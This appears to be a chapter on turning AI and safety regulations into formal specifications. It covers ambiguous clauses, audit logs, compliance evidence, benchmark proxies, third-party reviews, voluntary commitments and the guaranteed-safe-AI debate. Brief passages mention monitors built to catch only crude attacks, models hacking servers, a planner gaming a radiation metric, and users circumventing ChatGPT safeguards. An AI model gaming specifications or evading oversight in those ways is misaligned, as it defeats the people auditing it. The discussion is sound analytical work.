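A clause that looks exact can still have two readings, and the translator may choose one without reporting the choice. An and colleagues illustrate Amazon's service with a park's admission policy. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to come in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits worth $1 each for $0.60, in batches of five, and use them for up to half the fee, but the discount then falls to 25%. Finally, "A federal tax of 10% applies to the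 final expense."

The visitor has $35.40. Without credits, the fee is $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is more than the visitor has. With 15 credits, the fee is $38.13, but the visitor pays only $9 for the credits and $23.13 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. The service therefore does not approve a chatbot's answer that $35.40 is not enough, whereas two Claude models wrongly accepted it.

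This verdict depends on reading "final expense" as the money the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the $38.13 fee instead, it comes to $3.81 and the total to $35.94, so the chatbot was right. The service reports a confidence of 1.0 because three models translated the visitor's question and the chatbot's answer identically. That score doesn't measure whether the tax clause was read correctly, because somebody chose that reading when translating the policy into formulas. An and colleagues acknowledge that policies often contain ambiguities that only experts can resolve. Their service lets experts edit the rules, but an expert has to notice the problem first.

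Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose a way to keep several readings in view. Their example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a language model might write four formulas:

| Formula | Every request must have |
|---|---|
| A | Security certificates on both sides, and a signed token that authorises payments |
| B | Security certificates on both sides, and an approved network address |
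| C | Security certificates on both sides |
| D | Any valid credential, such as a password-like key |

A solver can compare how strict these formulas are. A and B each entail C, and C entails D, but neither A nor B entails the other. The right formula depends on the context. If the company must follow the card industry's security standard, which requires proof of authorisation for payments specifically, the right formula is A, because only A includes such proof.

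Acar and Goldweber observe that users often don't need an exact translation. A company that enforces the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the intended meaning, so that no breach gets through. A customer who relies on the company's compliance needs one no stricter than the intended meaning, so as not to assume too much. Their method searches for both. At each step from one formula to a neighbouring one, it asks a language model only about the cases where the two differ, for example whether the requests that D allows and C forbids still count as authenticated.

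Suppose the search establishes that C is strict enough and that the requirement guarantees at least D. The cases in between satisfy

D ∧ ¬C

meaning that every request has some credential but at least one lacks the certificates. Acar and Goldweber call this formula the ambiguity residue. If some case satisfies it, the formulas leave the requirement's meaning open there, and the policy's author can answer a definite question: is a key without a certificate enough?

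The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, tested the method on 20 of the company's security properties and had experts judge the results. None of the formulas that the method selected for enforcement was too weak. Picking the largest group of equivalent translations gave a formula that was too weak in 25% of cases. Asking the same language model to judge each formula as a whole did so equally often, and rejected every candidate in another 30% of cases. With only 20 cases, the method's true failure rate could still be up to about 14%. In a further 152 cases, the researchers inspected only those that a language model had flagged as suspect and found three failures, so there may be more among the rest. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the language model never wrongly accepts a step, and these failures show that it sometimes does.

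## Checking requirements by records, measurement and judgement

Once a policy's author has decided what a requirement means, someone still has to check whether a company has met it. Sometimes a record is enough, as when a publication date shows that a report came out within 30 days. Sometimes someone has to measure something, such as a filter's error rate, to see whether it is below a bound. If the requirement is that a safeguard be "adequate", a person has to judge whether it is.

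A single sentence often needs all three. Suppose a framework contains the clause "If the filter misses more than 5% of harmful requests, the developer must within 30 days take adequate corrective action and publish a report". With time in days, we can write:

G (miss_rate > 0.05 → F≤30 adequate ∧ F≤30 published)

| Predicate | What settles it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *published* | A record of the publication date | Someone backdates the report |
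| *miss_rate > 0.05* | A test on a sample of harmful requests | The sample is easier than what real users send |
| *adequate* | A reviewer's judgement of the correction | Another reviewer would disagree |

It is better to sort predicates than whole sentences. A translator who sorted whole sentences would probably put this one under judgement because of the word "adequate", and nobody would then automate the other two checks.

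### Auditing with an incomplete log

In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) developed an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and leaves the rest to people. They applied it to the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule restricts when hospitals and others may pass on patients' information. Earlier work had expressed all 84 of the rule's clauses about transmitting information in a temporal logic.

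The researchers call a predicate "objective" if a program can decide it from the log, and "subjective" if it needs human input. For example, a hospital may give the police information about a patient if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. No program can look up that belief, so the formula includes it as a judgement predicate and leaves it undefined.

Based on the log, each condition is true, false or unknown. The algorithm replaces the true conditions with ⊤ ("true") and the false ones with ⊥ ("false"), and leaves the unknown ones unchanged. We can then simplify the result, since ⊤ ∧ p and ⊥ ∨ p both reduce to p, while ⊥ ∧ p is false and ⊤ ∨ p is true whatever p is. The simplified formula is the residual policy. When the log grows or a person supplies an answer, the algorithm runs again on this smaller formula.

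Here is one of the researchers' simplified policies. A hospital may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented beforehand. For each message with health information, we can write:

sent → (doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ consented

The log settles *doctor* and usually *consented*. Whether a stated purpose counts as treatment is left to a person. Suppose the hospital has sent four messages:

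| Message | *doctor* | *consented* | Residual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to the patient's doctor, for "physiotherapy" | True | False | treatment |
| B, to an advertiser | False | False | ⊥ (breach) |
| C, to a life insurer | False | True | ⊤ (complies) |
| D, to the patient's doctor, for "staff training" | True | Unknown (stored on another server) | treatment ∨ consented |

For message A, the formula becomes (⊤ ∧ treatment) ∨ ⊥, which simplifies to *treatment*, so a person has to decide whether physiotherapy is treatment. Nobody needs to decide anything about B or C. For D, it makes sense to check the other server first, because the purpose doesn't matter if the patient consented.

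These results depend on the log containing every consent. If patients can also consent on paper, a missing entry means "unknown" rather than "false", and B would no longer be a proven breach.

The policy applies to infinitely many possible messages, so a program can't check them all. Garg and colleagues therefore require each "for every" to come with a condition that can be checked against the log and that holds in only finitely many cases, such as "the hospital sent this message". The program checks those cases and keeps the general rule for messages that aren't in the log yet. The researchers proved that every run ends, that the residual policy gives the same result as the original on all later versions of the log, and that it contains only conditions whose truth is still unknown.

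Another of their policies gives patients a right to their own records. The records department must reply at the earliest feasible time, and no later than 30 days after the request. Suppose the log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice asked for her record on day 3. The residual policy contains a duty to reply to her by day 33. If the log passes day 33 without a reply, the department is in breach, whatever anyone thinks was feasible. If it replies on day 20, the program can confirm the sender, the recipient and the deadline, which leaves:

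contains_record ∧ ¬feasible(day 3) ∧ ¬feasible(day 7)

A person must read the message and decide whether the department could have replied on either of the earlier days. The formula covers only moments that appear in the log. If the department could have replied on day 12 but the log has no entry for that day, the program won't flag that day for a person to judge, although the English policy clearly covers it.

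Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could decide every condition in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses, or 20%, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43 clauses, people would have to decide more than a fifth of the conditions. These estimates are based on the conditions in the text, not on cases in a hospital's log. In practice, people may have less to decide, since nobody had to judge the purpose of messages B and C. But a single unresolved judgement can also delay a case in which the program has decided every other condition.

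The algorithm also relies on the sender to tag each message correctly with the patient's name, the kind of information and the purpose. If a clerk forgets to tag a message as containing health information, the program never applies the rule to it and reports nothing. The accuracy of the tags is a domain assumption, and somebody has to open a sample of messages to check it.

### Compliance evidence in OSCAL

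An audit program needs records to read, and many companies write theirs by hand, separately from the code that trains their models. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) write in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* that the evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it. They propose using the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a cybersecurity format that NIST developed. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, requires it.

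In OSCAL, a requirement becomes one or more "controls". Separate files list the available controls, select those that apply, describe how a system implements them, plan the tests, record the results and track repairs. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 properties for AI. Three of them are a metric, a comparison and a threshold, which together make a small formula such as

disparate_impact > 0.80

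Other properties specify when the check applies and whether a failure should be logged silently, trigger a warning or halt the work. Further fields record the risk behind the control, the reason for the threshold and the people consulted about it. A critic can use these fields to see whose judgement the threshold reflects, but they don't make the threshold right.

The team's software runs the controls while a developer trains a model. It saves the results with a list of the software used and digital fingerprints of the data and the model. An auditor can later use the fingerprints to confirm that a file is the one the developer tested.

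They tried this on two kinds of system that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, one that marks out regions in medical images and one that scores credit applicants. The credit model was trained on 1,000 German loan records. Disparate impact is the rate of favourable outcomes in the worse-off group divided by the rate in the better-off group.

| Control | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
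| Data: balance between the two outcomes | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Data: disparate impact by gender | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Data: disparate impact by age | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Model: accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum of 0.70 | Pass |
| Model: gap between genders in positive decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

Under the strictest setting, the failure on age would have stopped training. The team instead reweighted the records by gender, which left the age disparity unchanged, and the software listed that disparity as an open problem. The trial therefore shows that the software can record a failure and keep it visible, but not that the resulting credit model was compliant.

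The result for gender depends heavily on the metric. The article gives the underlying rates as 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.787, which would fail the control that the table marks as passed. But these rates are probably the shares of bad risks rather than of the favourable outcome, since 300 of the 1,000 borrowers in this dataset are bad risks. The shares of good risks would then be 64.84% and 72.32%, and their ratio of about 0.90 would pass comfortably. The team checked its files against NIST's official template, but a file can fit the template with any of these three results in it.

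The thresholds are also open to question. The 0.80 comes from a US hiring guideline, although the trial concerns European lending, and the limit for age is much looser than the one for gender. Cilla Ugarte works for Venturalítica, which develops the software.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a similar file for AI agents already in use. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to escalate, and can list the evidence the agent must log. Escalation is a sensible way to handle a judgement predicate because the agent must stop and refer the decision to a person instead of guessing.

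### Whether a measurement captures the duty

An OSCAL control can use any metric, so someone has to decide which metrics correspond to which legal duties. COMPL-AI, a 2024 framework by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, does this for language models and the EU AI Act. It starts from six broad principles, such as transparency and non-discrimination, derives narrower technical requirements from each, and assigns benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to those requirements. The researchers ran the benchmarks on 12 models and found weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness.

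Each benchmark is a proxy for a duty. To test a proxy, we can look for a system that passes the benchmark but breaches the duty, and for one that fails the benchmark but complies. If neither could exist, the benchmark and the duty would be equivalent. Here are three duties with the kind of test that COMPL-AI uses for them:

| Duty | Proxy | Passes but breaches | Fails but complies |
|---|---|---|---|
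| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Ask the model whether it is human | The model answers honestly but nobody thinks to ask | The model answers badly, but the app shows a clear notice first |
| Avoid discrimination | Ask questions that invite a stereotyped answer | The model avoids stereotypes in the test but ranks job applicants by postcode | The model gives stereotyped answers, but the product only sorts invoices |
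| Cope with errors and faults | Reword standard test questions slightly | The model copes with new wording but not with missing data | The model stumbles on history questions that its users never ask |

None of the three proxies is equivalent to its duty, partly because a benchmark tests a model, whereas many of the Act's duties concern a whole system in a particular use. The results are still useful evidence, since a model that often gives stereotyped answers deserves a closer look before anyone uses it to rank job applicants. But COMPL-AI reports scores between 0 and 1, and the Act doesn't set a pass mark, so someone must also choose a threshold.

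Measuring a system's actual decisions tests the duty more directly, but it can still miss a breach. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. A lender approves exactly the 60 men who would repay, and picks 60 women at random. The approval rates are equal, so the lender passes a control that limits the gap between them. But only about 36 of the 60 chosen women would repay, so the lender has refused about 24 creditworthy women and no creditworthy men. A second control that compared approval rates among people who would repay could catch this, if the lender could identify them.

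Proxies work best when the duty itself concerns a measurable quantity. The European specifications for HIV tests are an example, because people mainly want such a test to give the right result.

### Third-party compliance reviews

When a requirement needs judgement, it matters who judges and what they can see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside party could assess whether an AI developer follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A compliance review doesn't assess this, so a company with a very weak framework could pass one every year.

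The reviewer could apply the framework as written, which is cheap but leaves the reviewer to interpret phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Alternatively, the reviewer could translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one, or into a list of processes and rate how mature each one is. A list of controls is the closest of these to a formal specification. Take an invented promise, "We will adequately test every model before release". The controls might be:

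- The test report is dated before the release.
- The tests cover every risk that the framework names.
- A named specialist judged the tests adequate and wrote down the reasons.

An accountant can confirm the date from records, and probably the coverage, but can't tell whether the specialist's judgement was good. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could begin with one of the big accounting firms and, for a more ambitious review, add experts in the relevant field or a firm that evaluates AI models.

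Reviewers can check much more when they have access to a company's internal information. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer with access to internal reports, staff interviews and monitoring systems could have found out how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. But they would still have had to choose between the two readings of the clause, or ask OpenAI to choose one and publish it.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit and may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviews could also reassure competitors, which is useful when a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. But a reviewer could leak security details or model weights (the files that contain a trained model), employees might censor themselves, and a mistaken "pass" would create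 false confidence. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by logging which files a reviewer opens and providing supervised reading rooms, as other sensitive industries do. False confidence is harder to prevent, especially if the reviewer depends on the company for future work.

The value of a review also depends on what the company does afterwards. In the most minimal version that the researchers describe, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found, so an outsider would learn almost nothing. In the most comprehensive version, the reviewer uses detailed controls every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. When the study came out in 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

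### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

People without inside access have to rely on what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such material to assess eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on capabilities.

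The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company received a 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 of 30 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

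Turning a commitment into yes/no questions doesn't remove the need for judgement. One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and two readers of the same blog post could disagree about whether it does.

A score of 0 also covers two situations that Garg and colleagues' algorithm keeps apart. The company may have published evidence that falls short, or it may have published nothing, in which case the right value is "unknown". The distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. That commitment has three indicators, which gave 48 scores, and about eight of them were 1. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a cautious company might have good reason to keep the details secret. If we treat every 0 as unknown, the true share of indicators met could be anywhere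 from 17% to 100%. For the commitment on public reporting, however, a 0 does mean "false", because a company that published nothing has broken its promise.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion, and let the public verify the result. They also recommend that commitments fit the kind of company making them. Some of the 2023 signatories largely didn't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them.

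### Sorting the accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it isn't legally binding and comes with no penalties or supervising agency. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quote most of the text, and we can sort its commitments by what would settle them:

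| Commitment | Records | Measurements | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run "robust internal controls" on models' capabilities and alignment, and to ensure that models don't hack | Monitoring logs for each named area, such as biosecurity; incident reports | Share of planted misbehaviour that the monitoring detects | Whether the controls are robust; whether access was "unintended" |
| Empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that issues are remedied | The team's appointment; dates when issues opened and closed | Repeat tests after a repair | Whether the team has real power; whether an issue is remedied |
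| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Contract; audit reports | The auditor's own tests | Whether the auditor is independent |
| Appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work | Board resolution; minutes; reports received | None needed | Whether members are independent and oversee effectively |
| Meet regularly to establish standards and best practices | Dates of meetings; agreed documents | Effect of the new standards on test results | Whether the standards improve safety |

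Every row includes at least one judgement, but most also have a part that an outsider could check if the companies released the records. The commitment about hacking is ambiguous as well. The text mentions hacking as something that the internal controls should prevent. A company could therefore argue that it has complied once it has robust controls with this aim, even if a model later breaks into somebody's server. On a stricter reading, the company promises the outcome:

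G ¬unintended_access

A single break-in would violate this formula, and the incident report would be enough to prove it.

The internal team and the auditor must both check whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If the company designs a monitor to flag only the crudest attacks and the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitor works as intended. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

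The companies have since added some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by then, so a company whose committee has not met by that date has not clearly broken the commitment.

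With dates, we can apply the residual-policy method. Leaving out the committee, the promises become:

team ∧ auditor ∧ independent ∧ process ∧ standards

The first four are due by 31 December and *standards* by 31 January. Suppose that on 1 January a company's records show a team, a contract with an auditor and an announced process. The residual policy is then

independent ∧ standards

Somebody has to judge whether the auditor is independent, perhaps by looking at how much other work it does for the company. *Standards* can't be checked until the end of the month. If the records showed that the company had hired no auditor, the whole formula would already be false.

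The word *standards* here means only that some minimum standards exist, because the companies haven't announced what those standards must contain. The accord's four layers also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings. Unless companies publish them anyway, anyone who scores the accord from public evidence will struggle, as Wang and colleagues did, to tell a broken promise from one kept in private.

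## Requirements that resist formalisation

Somebody still has to judge whether a company's auditor is independent, however many records the company keeps. There are also four arguments for the stronger claim that formal specifications fail, or mislead people, where safety matters most. A small robot is enough to test these arguments. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store full of steel drums. The rover measures radiation at set waypoints to check the drums, keeps a given distance from them, and must avoid high-radiation areas "if it can".

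### No definition settles every future case

The argument from open texture has three premises:

1. A specification is finite, and its author chooses the predicates in advance.
2. Some future cases will differ from everything the author considered.
3. In such a case, the formula may give no answer, or one that its author would reject.

No finite specification therefore settles every future case correctly. If the store replaces some drums with concrete boxes, a rule about the distance to *drums* lets the rover drive right up to a box, although nobody decided that this was safe.

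The best reply accepts the conclusion and limits the damage. A translator can leave the uncertain part as a judgement predicate and fix everything around it. For the high-radiation areas, with time in minutes:

G (high → unavoidable ∧ F≤10 reported)

The log records when the rover was in such an area and whether it reported this within ten minutes. A person only has to decide whether being there was unavoidable. The algorithm that Garg and colleagues built for hospital records would single out that question.

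This works well when the judgement is a small part of the requirement. It doesn't help with "the rover must operate safely", which becomes G safe and leaves the whole requirement in one undefined predicate. The concrete boxes also show that open texture can affect a predicate everyone considered settled. A specification therefore needs a way to revisit its definitions, such as a required review of the glossary whenever the store changes its equipment.

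### A number can conceal a political decision

A regulator that sets an "acceptable" risk decides how much danger some people must bear for benefits that may go mostly to others. Measurements can show the size of the danger and the benefits, but not whether the trade-off is fair. Setting a numerical limit is therefore a political decision, which the public may overlook because the number looks like engineering data.

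Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a principle behind much of British safety regulation, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. We could write this for a safety measure x as

required(x) ↔ cost(x) ≤ g · v · deaths_prevented(x)

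where v is the value in money of preventing one death, and g is how many times the benefit a company must be willing to spend. Suppose new shielding would cost £6 million and prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over the life of the store, and v is £2 million. The benefit is then £1 million. If g is 3, the company may leave the shielding out, and if g is 10, it must install it. No calculation can determine g.

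Defenders of formalisation reply that the words "grossly disproportionate" contain the same decision, but nobody can inspect it. Once the regulator publishes g = 3, a trade union can ask why it isn't 10, just as critics can dispute the braking values in a model of safe following distance. The reply is convincing only if the union can take its objection to someone with the power to change the number. If a technical committee sets g in private, the formula does hide a political decision.

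A single number can also leave out a distinction that people care about. The formula gives equal weight to the death of a worker who accepted the job's risks and the death of a child who lives next to the site. A translator could weight them differently, but choosing the weights would be another political decision.

### A precise rule invites literal compliance

Suppose the regulator requires at least 99% of the rover's readings to be below a limit but doesn't restrict where the waypoints are. The operator can then comply by moving the waypoints away from the leaking drums instead of paying for expensive repairs.

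This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable for an AI system that is good at planning. A program that planned the rover's route to maximise the share of low readings would steer it away from leaks, even if nobody intended it to.

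The usual remedy is to combine several precise rules with a general duty:

- Every drum must be within two metres of a waypoint.
- An inspector chooses some extra waypoints without notice.
- The operator must not arrange patrols so that they miss leaks.

A floor plan shows whether the waypoints are close enough, and the operator can't prepare for the inspector's choices. The general duty covers unforeseen tricks, such as running patrols only while the most suspect drums are behind a temporary shield.

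However, the general duty brings back some of the uncertainty that the precise rules removed, and an honest operator may not know how much care is enough. Someone outside the company also has to enforce the duty, since a developer that judges its own good faith will rarely find itself at fault. The threat of a fine cannot deter a route-planning program, so people have to inspect its routes.

### A proof covers a model, not the world

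Suppose somebody proves that the rover never hits a drum. The argument from the model gap is:

1. The proof starts from formulas that describe the rover and the store.
2. Some of these formulas may be false. For example, the map may lack a drum that arrived yesterday.
3. The proof remains valid even if they are false.

The proof alone can't establish that the real rover never hits a drum. Similarly, the chemical plant's alarm failed because of limescale on the temperature probe, even though the alarm program was correct.

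Engineers can respond by monitoring a specification's assumptions while the machine runs. A rover, for example, can compare its laser scans with its map and stop if they differ by more than ten centimetres. It can then operate safely without a perfect map, provided the scanner works and stopping is safe. However, engineers can't monitor assumptions that nobody has written down, and a warning may come too late to act on, for example if software has already escaped from a leaking sandbox.

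*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simple way to allow for the remaining doubt. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the requirement holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. To be 95% confident that ε is that small, a tester would need about 30,000 independent steps without a mismatch, in conditions like those the rover will meet. Guarantees over many steps therefore require a very accurate model, or frequent checks that let the calculation restart.

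### Three hard cases

The EU AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system is especially easy to satisfy on paper. A formal version could require that someone review each recommendation before it takes effect and have a working stop button, but a reviewer who approved everything after two seconds would comply. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, give two reasons why oversight can fail, neither of which would show up in a log of approvals: people may not understand how the system reached a decision, and staff may not feel safe disagreeing with it.

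A hospital could instead plant 40 wrong recommendations and count how many its doctors reject. This is a better proxy, but the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The hospital could also interview doctors confidentially to find out whether they feel free to overrule the system. Combining precise rules with a general duty therefore helps here, but somebody would still have to weigh both results and judge whether the oversight is effective.

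A duty to use "state of the art" protection is easier, even though the phrase is meant to change its content over time. A formula can refer to a list that an outside body keeps up to date. With time in days:

G (listed(x) → F≤180 adopted(x))

This rule requires a company to adopt each protection on the list within 180 days, but the list may lag behind the science. According to Habli and colleagues, concern about such delays was part of why British regulators moved from prescriptive rules to broad goals. A general duty to adopt any clearly better measure that specialists already know would fill the gap. Whoever writes the list must also make a value choice about whether "state of the art" means the best protection that exists or the best that a typical company can afford.

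A duty to look for unknown risks resists formalisation most. A formula can mention only the kinds of risk that its author could name, and a log without findings could mean that there were no risks or that nobody searched properly. Rules can at least govern the effort, for instance by requiring outside testers. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, advises that assessors who find no negative evidence at all probably haven't looked hard enough. We could turn this advice into a rule:

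G (search_ended ∧ ¬findings → F≤30 second_search)

A company could avoid the second search by reporting a trivial fault. Having two teams search separately is more informative. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 10 faults are found by both. Team A found two thirds of B's faults, so if it found two thirds of all faults, there are about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. A danger that neither team can imagine has no effect on the numbers, so people still have to judge whether the search was imaginative enough.

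### General principles in space and nuclear regulation

Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, compare two kinds of regulation. Rules for human drivers and pilots are clear enough that researchers have formalised them and proved that autonomous systems obey some or all of them. In the space and nuclear sectors, applications differ so much that general safety principles have developed instead. Regulators can apply these principles to new kinds of machine, but the principles are hard to formalise.

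The difference makes sense because traffic rules can take lanes and vehicles for granted, while a principle that must cover both a satellite and a waste-handling arm can't mention the parts of either. Some guidance is deliberately imprecise so that it can apply widely. For example, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), a guide from a working group of safety specialists, uses terms such as "appropriate".

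In February 2019, Farrell and others held a workshop on the security of robots in space, with 29 people from universities and industry. The discussion showed that the existing rules were inadequate and often ignored. A satellite that doesn't meet the European Space Agency's requirements may still reach orbit through another organisation, and formalising the requirements wouldn't change that.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks the safety of any system on a nuclear site. Its guides describe good practice more than they prescribe it, and in 2020 none of them dealt specifically with autonomous systems. Luckcuck and Farrell's group held two workshops with ONR staff, site operators and robot developers. At the second, participants discussed two laser cutters and two robots for remote handling or maintenance, and compared the hazards of each machine under human and autonomous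 control.

Participants noticed that when a robot fails, a person may have to go back into the dangerous area it was meant to keep them out of. Transporting and cleaning the robot also creates hazards away from its usual workplace. A specification that covered only the robot's normal task would miss both problems. Participants also found no standard practice for building robots that can be robustly verified.

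The researchers therefore set out to change how developers build the machines, instead of translating the principles word for word. The result was *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper that ONR staff co-authored. Its seven recommendations include these:

- Define each task clearly, for example by its inputs, outputs, steps and possible failures.
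- Make components that take decisions as transparent and verifiable as possible.
- Place a more analysable "governor" between an unpredictable component, such as a neural network, and the rest of the system.
- Apply the strongest methods to the most critical components, and combine proofs with simulation and physical tests.
- Monitor the system in use, to bridge the "reality gap" between the designers' assumptions and actual conditions.
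- Trace every requirement through the design to the finished system.

Following this advice gives a translator something definite to formalise. A developer can write a formula for the distance between this rover and these drums, but nobody can write one for "keep risks low" that fits every nuclear robot. In the design by Luckcuck and colleagues, an inspector can ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint. The software tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum. The inspector can then judge whether the required distance is adequate.

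The white paper also cites a study in defence of simulation. A field test of a robot revealed 33 bugs, and researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation. This is encouraging, but one robot is a small sample. The white paper's recommendations include phrases such as "as possible", so a regulator still has to judge whether a developer has done enough.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

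Skalse and colleagues would give formal specifications a much larger role. In what they call "guaranteed safe AI", a system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

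In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the world model supplies the domain assumptions K, and the safety specification is the requirement R. The first argument for the approach is that testers can miss a fault, whereas a proof covers every input the world model allows. Experts tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Its proposed ways of obtaining one include the following:

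| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Write limited properties by hand, such as "the drone stays in this region" | Other dangers remain uncovered |
| Write the structure in logic and let neural networks recognise concepts that are hard to define | The networks may misjudge unusual cases |
| Let AI systems draft small parts that people audit | The auditors may miss a fault |
| Learn people's preferences from data | Different preferences can fit the same data, however much there is |
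| Use a cautious condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary | The condition also forbids harmless actions |

Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of each part. For example, they can define a collision without defining what it means for a camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could also help by finding cases that satisfy one candidate specification but violate another.

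Skalse and colleagues concede much of what the sceptics say. They call "harm" a vague predicate, and they want the public to set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. But they point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that every approach relies on assumptions about the world, which they write down in theirs.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without such bounds are. To show that proofs are feasible, he describes software that turned a neural network's method for adding numbers into ordinary code, which his team then proved correct for all numbers. But that proof relied on an exact specification of addition that everyone accepts, and there is no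 such specification of harm.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. The formal guarantee for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered only programming errors. By one analysis, these account for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof would leave the rest.

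Dickson discusses specifications that are even harder to write. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, we would have to define harm and then predict what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation has no clear definition either, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

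Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares the demands of the biological proposals to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

The objection about simulating bodies applies to a specification that mentions harm, but not to every useful one. Skalse and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. For every sequence x, its specification might be

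G (synthesised(x) → ¬on_blacklist(x))

A program can check this by comparing sequences, without simulating anyone. However, a newly designed virus wouldn't be on the list. A stricter rule would stop it:

G (synthesised(x) → approved(x))

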